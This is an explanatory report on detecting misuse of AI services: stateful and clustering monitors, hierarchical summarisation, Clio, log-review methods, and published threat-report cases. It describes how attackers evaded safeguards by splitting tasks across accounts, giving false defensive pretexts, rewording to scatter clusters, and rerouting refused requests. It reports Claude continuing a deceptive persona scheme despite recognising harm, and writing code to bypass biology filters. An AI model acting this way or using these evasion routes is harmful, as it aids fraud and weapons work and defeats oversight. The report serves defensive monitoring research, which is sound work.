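*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from direct harm, in which at least one message carries out a harmful intent by itself:

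there is a message cᵢ and a harmful intent h in H such that cᵢ realises h

A filter that judges messages separately can only test whether each message expresses a harmful intent by itself. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task across several messages, so every message can pass this test even though together they carry out the harmful intent.

However, the same paper notes that an agent working through a split task typically takes smaller harmful steps, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the final one. A filter that catches one of these steps can stop the attack without detecting the larger plan.

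Misuse split across turns of one conversation is easier to detect than misuse split across several conversations, because a classifier can read everything said so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as Google's selected probe, so a better monitor can catch more of these attacks from the same conversation.

Misuse split across accounts is much harder to detect. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a test attack of this kind and tried it on difficult cybersecurity exercises. The model that directed the attack could solve none of them alone, but it solved between 36.7 and 40 percent when it could pass pieces of the work to a stronger model that never saw the whole task.

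The team then tested a standard monitor, a language model that reads one context at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only 20 percent of those that used separate accounts. On average, it stopped the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, but the distributed attacks could carry out almost the entire exploit before it caught them.

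### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Brown and colleagues also built a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
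3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones from other accounts. It then allows or refuses the new request.

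The system adds up the highest scores in a cluster to decide whether to review it. Suppose it refuses any single request that scores above 0.8 and reviews a cluster when the top five scores add up to more than 2. Five accounts each send one request in the same cluster, and each request scores 0.45. Every request is below the refusal threshold, but the scores add up to 2.25, so the fifth request triggers a review.

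Clusters also reduce computation. If a service has a million earlier requests in 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. For about 99 percent of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor. The rest took longer, mainly because the language model had to review them.

The attacks were hidden in harmless recordings of coding agents and web tasks. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

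| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor caught more attacks with the same number of false alarms, or the same number of attacks with about half the false alarms. It also detected attacks sooner. In one comparison, the measure of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

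The standard monitor did far better here than in the first test, where it caught 20 percent. This may be partly because an attack made up of many requests gives the monitor many chances to refuse one. A single refusal may not stop the attacker, though, so the share of attacks caught probably overstates the share prevented.

The false alarm rates are too high for blocking ordinary traffic. A rate of 1.47 percent is about 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's production system flagged traffic, and a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would refuse 147,000 of them. Real misuse is also likely to be much rarer than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. For now, a system like this looks more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for refusing requests.

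The team also had six people attack successive versions for two months, with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and found two weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could scatter related requests across several clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The final design addresses the scattering by checking a group of nearby clusters instead of one. To reduce false alarms, it removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious requests.

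Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same attempt even after they switch accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

The system groups requests by content, so it works without evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. But it can't determine whether they do. Thirty students on the same security course might send similar questions in the same week, and their cluster could look much like one attacker with thirty accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that monitors with memory have succeeded when they had access to the whole history the attacker was drawing on. A company doesn't have that history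 if some of the pieces went to another company's model.

### Expert work that could serve either purpose

Any classifier that reads only the question has to give the same score to a locksmith and a burglar who ask the same thing about the same lock.

A better classifier can still remove mistakes about an exchange's subject, as Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did for Fable 5. To correct the remaining mistakes, the company needs information about the person, such as proof of employment or permission from the owner of the system being tested.

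This information mattered in one of Anthropic's own cases. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. It was concerned partly because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

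In that case, the application contained the clue. A more careful applicant could leave the institute out or name a different one, and a classifier has no way to check. A longer history may not help either, because an expert in a weapons programme may send years of competent, consistent questions that look like any other scientist's.

### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the full set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give a monitor a complete list. Exam halls have the same problem on a smaller scale. One that bans phones may have no rule about smartwatches, even though everyone would agree that looking up answers on one is cheating.

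Specialised classifiers add to the problem because each is designed to detect only certain harms and leave the rest to other safeguards. If no safeguard covers a harm, requests involving it get through even when every classifier works as intended.

One remedy is to let a monitor flag harms beyond those described to it. Sumers and colleagues gave their monitor a description of known harms and told it to flag anything else plainly harmful as well. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the description didn't specifically cover.

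A monitor given discretion may be inconsistent about cases that the rules don't address, and honest users can't know in advance what it will flag. Discretion therefore suits a system that refers cases to people better than one that refuses requests outright. At Anthropic, reviewers confirmed violations before the company acted against a user.

Once someone has noticed a new harm, the company can write a rule against it and train a classifier to detect it. Noticing the harm is harder because, as Sumers and colleagues explain, there is far too much unflagged traffic for people to read, and reading it could invade users' privacy.

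### Traffic that no filter covers

Making a filter more sensitive doesn't help it catch misuse in traffic it never checks. Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

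About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. According to a footnote in the report, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

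A software setting meant only for internal use caused the problem. It turned off blocking and also stopped the system from recording flags or sending them for review. The lack of flags probably helped the problem last so long, since they might have alerted someone that harmful-looking exchanges were still going through. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous Risk Report in February.

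Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them. Constantin reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate red-teaming. According to Clubic, human reviewers then read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual uses, but no clearly worrying misuse.

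This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out misuse. Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a likely route for an attacker, and people read only 30 transcripts from that group. If these were a random sample of the 378 that Sonnet marked, as many as one in ten of the 378 could have been malicious without any appearing in the sample. Sonnet may also have missed some harmful transcripts, especially if it judged each message separately, because it would then have had the same difficulty with split tasks as other filters that work this way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review, covers a different part of the report, so it doesn't test these findings.

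The Risk Report describes a second way around the filters. Clubic reports that contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to unreleased models, including Mythos Preview for two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document, adds that the key allowed unrestricted conversations and that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

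Anthropic concluded that other similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak.

A better classifier would not have closed either gap. A company could find gaps like the first by regularly sending a known test request through every route to the model and checking that the classifier flags it. It could also compare the number of exchanges the model answered with the number the classifier scored. Over those eleven months, the two totals would have differed by about 133 million.

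## How can millions of stored conversations be searched for misuse?

Companies need language models to search their logs, because a large service produces far more text than people can read. Suppose a service stores 10 million exchanges a day. At one minute per exchange, reading one day's logs would take about 20,800 people working eight-hour shifts. A model can read everything and pass a small part of it to human reviewers. Its findings depend largely on whether it examines exchanges one by one, by account or across the whole service.

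### Why a random sample misses patterns

The simplest way to reduce the reading is to take a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 1 percent of the day's exchanges, and a click farm has sent 200 requests from one account. The chance that they read at least one of these is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

However, one friendly review of a phone case looks innocent. If a reviewer would need to see three similar requests to become suspicious, the odds are much worse:

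| Exchanges read from the account | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three or more | 32% |

Even 32 percent is too optimistic, because the sample contains 100,000 exchanges, enough to keep about 208 reviewers busy. If the exchanges were assigned at random, the chance that the same reviewer would get three particular ones would be about 1 in 43,000.

A reviewer who saw all 200 requests together would notice the pattern at once. But if the same staff read whole accounts instead of scattered exchanges, they could cover only about 1 percent of accounts and would probably never open the click farm's. Reviewing by account therefore works only if software first scans every account and picks out the ones people should read.

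### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's method for this is hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers and colleagues developed to monitor Claude's use of computers. It has six steps:

1. A model reads one exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language.
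2. The system collects hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single account. Together they are short enough for a model to read at once, which the original exchanges are not.
3. A model uses the summaries to write a report on the account, with a breakdown of the kinds of use and an analysis of possible harms.
4. The model assigns the account to a harm tier. Its instructions define each tier and give examples of harmful behaviour.
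5. The model cites representative exchanges as evidence.
6. A person reads the reports that the tiers mark for review and checks them against the original exchanges.

For the click farm, each summary in the first step might describe a request for a short, favourable review in the voice of a particular customer. The account report might then describe 200 such reviews of one phone case, all written in one afternoon, and assign the account to a tier for suspected fraud.

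The monitor that flagged attempts to buy explosive ingredients, despite having no specific rule for them, worked this way. A user could write text meant to mislead the summariser, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret.

To test the first step, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original exchanges, which came from red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy and completeness. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these summaries, so a current model might do better.

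These error rates matter little when the misuse is repetitive. If 4 percent of the click farm's 200 summaries are inaccurate, about 192 still show what it is doing. The error rates matter more if one exchange out of 200 contains all the harm. An inaccurate summary of that exchange could hide it from the model that writes the account report, because that model is not given the original.

The account reports are harder to test because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers first read the report and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited exchanges and a random selection of others. The random selection is a useful precaution because the citations come from the same model that reached the conclusion and may make an ordinary account look worse than it is.

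Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable and used the reviewers' verdicts to improve the harm tiers. But this procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed misuse. If a report wrongly described an account as harmless, reviewers had no reason to open the exchanges and find the mistake.

### Grouping conversations from many accounts

An operation spread over fifty accounts may look harmless in each account's report. To find patterns of this kind, Anthropic built Clio, which groups similar conversations from many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

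1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary software can count the turns, while a model writes a short description of the topic or request.
2. It converts the descriptions into embeddings, as the stateful monitor does with requests.
3. It sorts the conversations into groups with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations and repeats the process until the groups settle.
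4. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary for the group.
5. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings. An analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to the details.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary contains private information. Searches for misuse skip both steps, because an operation run from two or three accounts could otherwise disappear from the results. A small number of authorised staff can trace these results back to individual accounts.

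The tool is still in use. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

Grouping conversations by meaning catches variations that a search for fixed phrases would miss, and it is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. Nearly all of that was for the first step. If the conversations were 20,000 tokens long, close to the average exchange in the 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic, the same run would cost about $525 at the same prices.

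### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand, then tested the whole system on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. The harmful conversations in the manual checks were real ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged.

| Check | Ordinary conversations | Harmful or flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary matches the conversation | 93% | 98% |
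| Title fits the group | 99% | 96% |
| Broader heading fits its contents | 95% | 99% |
| Whole system assigns the conversation to the right known topic | 94% | 84% |

The 94 percent accuracy comes from a test on 19,476 conversations covering 20 topics, where random guessing would score 5 percent. Accuracy was above 92 percent in all 15 languages tested.

Accuracy fell to 84 percent on 18 harmful topics, the kind of material a search for misuse has to sort. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about these topics, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the synthetic conversations. Some topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped, so not every mismatch was a serious error.

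This test was also easier than a real search because Clio received the correct list of broad topics, although it formed the small groups to assign to them itself. Nobody can supply that list when searching for unknown misuse. When Clio created its own headings for the same data, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

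Clio's main weakness is that it finds patterns across many conversations and can easily miss a single extreme one. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, even if it fits none of them well. Suppose one request for help with a weapon ends up in a group with 99 ordinary chemistry questions. The group's title will describe the chemistry questions. If a model rates each conversation for concern from 1 to 5, and the weapon request gets a 5 while the rest get a 1, the group's average is only 1.04.

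### Where the groups and the classifiers disagree

Clio can also reveal mistakes in a company's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning conversations were on this five-point scale, then calculated each group's average rating and the share of its conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly in step. The groups where they differed were useful for finding possible classifier errors. The classifiers might be missing misuse in a group with a high rating and few flags, or raising false alarms in one with a low rating and many flags.

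Comparing the groups with the classifiers' flags revealed several gaps. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material that users asked the model to translate. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The unflagged conversations were not necessarily all violations, since a group can contain milder requests, but Anthropic could see from the figures where to look.

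The false alarms were more surprising. The classifiers flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs, probably because requests containing personal details resembled attempts to track someone. They also flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A group of similar conversations shows that the same mistake affects many people, whereas a user complaint might reveal only one case.

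This comparison treats the model's concern ratings as correct. Tamkin and colleagues had some evidence for this, since the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in a check of 200 conversations. But if the model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, a group of conversations containing it will have a low rating and few flags, so nobody will have a reason to examine that group.

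### Searches that start from a lead

Clio is a tool for broad searches, in which investigators look for unusual patterns without suspecting anyone in particular. In a targeted search, they start with a lead, such as a flagged request or a warning from another company, and look for everything connected to it.

Anthropic gets its leads from automated detection, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It also pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, according to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. If one of these firms finds a stolen key for sale, investigators can look up everything sent with that key. They can then note a web address that appears in the requests and search for other accounts that mention it, each of which can provide a further lead.

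A lead helps because it raises the base rate, the share of searched accounts that are involved in misuse. Suppose an operation uses ten accounts, and an automated check flags 90 percent of involved accounts but also 5 percent of innocent ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 9 of the ten and about 50,000 innocent ones. If a shared web address narrows the search to 50 accounts that include all ten, the same check would flag 9 of the ten and 2 innocent ones. People could easily read the full history of all 11.

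However, accounts can share these details without working together. Customers of the same hosting company may share servers, and a popular prompt copied from a forum may appear in thousands of unrelated accounts. Investigators still have to read the conversations to find out whether the accounts were coordinated.

Investigators may also learn little from the first lead about the size of the operation. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity and learned only through later investigation that it was an espionage campaign.

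Targeted searches miss operations that no lead points to, so companies also need broad searches, which can supply new leads. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about American politics and Clio to group them. Staff read through the groups, most of which were harmless, and ran Clio again on some that looked suspicious. They then read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts that had broken the rules, mostly by producing ordinary campaign material.

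Some searches fall between the two types. When Anthropic searched the 133 million contractor exchanges that had bypassed its biological-weapons classifiers, it knew which traffic to examine and what kind of harm to look for but had no particular suspect.

### Checking the search itself

An automated search can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several research groups, gives practical advice on preventing this. It mainly covers logs from tests of AI models, but many of the same problems arise in searches for misuse.

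In one worked example, researchers looked for refusals in the logs of a cybersecurity test. They began with a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many ways. They therefore instructed a language model to sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

People who misuse a model vary their wording, and some deliberately use euphemisms, so keyword searches can miss their conversations. Keyword searches remain useful for finding exact details, such as a web address or a leaked key.

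A language model reviewing logs may report something that isn't there, overlook a detail in the middle of a long log, or carry on with the task in the log instead of assessing it. It may also refuse to analyse the material, which is a particular problem when the material is harmful. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long logs into parts, requiring the model to explain its verdict and cite the relevant passage, and including an "other" category for cases the instructions don't cover. They also advise repeating the checks whenever the model changes, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

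The wording of the instructions matters too. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and tested them first on the public WildChat collection. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. These errors were hard to catch because the researchers could not read the underlying conversations, as authorised safety staff can.

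Some of the categories in the three studies contained violations of Anthropic's rules, though none of the studies was about misuse. Anthropic says it routinely passes such findings to its Safeguards team.

The hardest error to measure is misuse that the search didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also review a sample of unflagged cases, which works well if the behaviour is fairly common. But if only 10 harmful exchanges remain among 10 million unflagged ones, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1 percent chance of containing any of them.

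Reviewers can find more errors per hour of reading by sampling where mistakes are most likely. Dubois and colleagues suggest cases that scored just below the threshold and cases where two search methods disagree. Reviewers can also run a broader search first and check what it finds. These samples can't be used directly to estimate the error rate for all traffic, because they deliberately overrepresent difficult cases.

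Rarity may also help explain why Anthropic gave offline monitoring for chemical and biological jailbreaks a lower priority in 2026. A year earlier, Sumers and colleagues wrote that the company was extending hierarchical summarisation to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks, to help experts understand how people used the model. A method can describe patterns of use well but still find few cases that a company can act on.

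### From a finding to a new filter

Findings from log review can help real-time monitors stop similar exchanges. Anthropic's investigators pass what they learn to the teams that maintain its classifiers, policies and products. The company says it strengthened its safeguards after every operation described in its September 2026 report.

If reviewers found that people were getting forbidden material by asking for translations, the company could update a classifier like those of Sharma and colleagues. It would add translation to the written policy and retrain the classifier on new synthetic examples, including harmless ones such as translations of medical leaflets.

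Before switching on the new version of the classifier, the company can run it on stored exchanges to see whether it would have caught the original cases and how many other requests it would have flagged. The test should include cases that the developers kept out of the training data, since a classifier may recognise the examples it was trained on but miss new ones.

False alarms are useful in the same way. The CVs and game statistics that Clio found can serve as harmless training examples, or as templates for synthetic ones.

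Examples from red-teaming need less investigation than ordinary users' exchanges. Anthropic already knows that the attempts made in its bug bounty are attacks, so it can train on them without first establishing what each person was trying to do.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken longer than hoped to fix jailbreaks found through the bounty and other outside testing. The choice of fix depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it preserves the model's abilities and how much the fix would affect honest users.

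Training a classifier on past findings also biases it, because the new examples include only misuse that somebody noticed. If reviewers mostly read what the current classifier flags, each new version will get better at recognising familiar kinds of misuse but improve little at recognising other kinds. Broad searches and samples of unflagged traffic help correct this by adding cases the classifier missed.

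Some findings should not become training examples for a classifier that judges single exchanges. If a company labelled the click farm's 200 requests as harmful, the classifier would learn to flag friendly reviews of phone cases, including those from honest customers. The company would do better to change how it monitors accounts, for example by adding bulk reviews to the summariser's harm tiers or by limiting how many reviews a new account can request in a day.

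## What has log review found that filters let through?

Companies publish some of their findings in threat reports, which describe misuse that their investigators have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. In many published cases, the filters let the requests through because each one was harmless on its own or fell outside what the filters were built to block. Investigators recognised the misuse only after reading many conversations together.

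### Harmless requests with a harmful purpose

In an early example from 2024, a group of accounts asked Claude for text that would help websites rank higher in Google's search results, which many honest publishers also want. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam, but these users worded their requests carefully, apparently to avoid detection. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, placed the accounts in their own cluster because they asked for almost nothing else. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts belonged to a spam network and removed them.

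Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that there is nothing wrong with generating keywords for a blog, but that it becomes abuse when someone does it "across tons of accounts". A filter cannot detect that pattern from a single request.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a much larger case of the same kind. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented personas. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas and had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out.

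The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but carried on. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the answers might have flagged those exchanges.

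Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the studio, including those of the studio's employees. It also alerted other AI companies, because the studio had used their models to make profile pictures and suggest replies to the real people it had hired for video calls.

### Attacks in small pieces

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected that September. The campaign depended on requests that looked like ordinary security work. The operators, whom Anthropic suspects of working for a state, had Claude carry out much of the hacking by itself. They split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests.

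Anthropic banned the accounts, but other attackers took up the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it in every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the original setup.

In another case from the 2026 report, an Iranian operator used free Claude accounts, registered to 16 one-person organisations, to build malware and a fake login page aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split a project into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Only someone who put the sessions together could see that the pieces made up a surveillance kit. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so it is unknown how much splitting the work helped.

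### A blocked request that exposed a reseller

A blocked request can also prompt log review. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application and every related exchange. Anthropic still opened an investigation because it was concerned about the combination of the research and a military institute.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that resold access to AI models. Its customers were dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent the scientists' requests through a service that stored no content.

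Much of what Anthropic reports about the platform seems to come from the developers' conversations instead. The developers used other accounts to get Claude's help with their software, and described the scientists as customers who were bothered by blocked requests. To keep them happy, the developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The classifier had blocked the scientists' requests to Claude, but the other company's model may have answered them.

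Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce needless refusals.

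The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups, from which Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The write-ups described the changes to the virus as removing functions, although the original application had proposed adding them. The filter that blocked the proposal evidently did not block this editing. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the milder description is one possible reason.

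### Biology work that the classifiers allowed

Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reported that Claude's classifiers did not block some of the other biology work and that a 30-day search found about 35 research efforts. Anthropic's report confirms both points, with important qualifications.

In three of its five biology cases, the classifiers allowed most or all of the work. In one, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, so the classifiers did not intervene. The account shared internet connections with a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and it had exchanged tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen customers within days.

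The other two cases involved researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing medicines. Anthropic says this work went "largely unimpeded" by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds, so a more accurate classifier with the same rules would still have let them through.

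Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to prove what their research was for. It would have needed another reason to ban a scientist doing the same work in a supported country.

In the remaining case, the filters worked but covered only some of the models. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The estimate is plausible given the models' limited abilities, but Anthropic was assessing its own models.

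The 30-day search covered activity linked to institutions in states that Anthropic considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic chose which institutions to search, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such research is among Claude's users in general.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

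Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

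The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic customer could easily reach. The prompts were unremarkable too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic.

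Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Bans had limited effect because the resale networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. The table shows how many exchanges it attributed to six of them.

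| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
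| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |

DeepSeek's figure rose about eightyfold. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it recognises. The later figures may also include some requests from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own customers, which Anthropic says the two companies secretly passed to Claude. Even so, the figures don't suggest that the first round of bans ended the copying. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

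Anthropic already had classifiers designed to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning when one company sent more than 12,000 trial requests to test different methods. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole operation instead of one account at a time. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale. Google (2026) reports that private companies around the world frequently try to copy its models, and it has disabled accounts in response. This supports the claim that such copying is common, but not Anthropic's accusations against particular companies.

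### What a ban cannot undo

Banning a user does not disable software they have already finished. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered roughly 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped him from developing the system further with Claude, but it ran on local computers with a different AI model, so the intelligence service could keep using it.

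A group in Yemen also used Claude while developing guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them, partly because the members hid what their software was for and split the work across sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

### Operators who described their own work

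Some users reveal an operation by asking a model to edit documents about it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against many other targets at home and abroad. These reports revealed a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

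OpenAI published a similar case on October 8, 2026. Russian operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. A filter would have little reason to block a progress report, which resembles ordinary office work, but these reports described the operation in detail. In KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the operators' use of AI "helped get them caught" in this case.

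The operators wrote that they had set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet had reported on one of the events. Polish coverage of the event then led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters.

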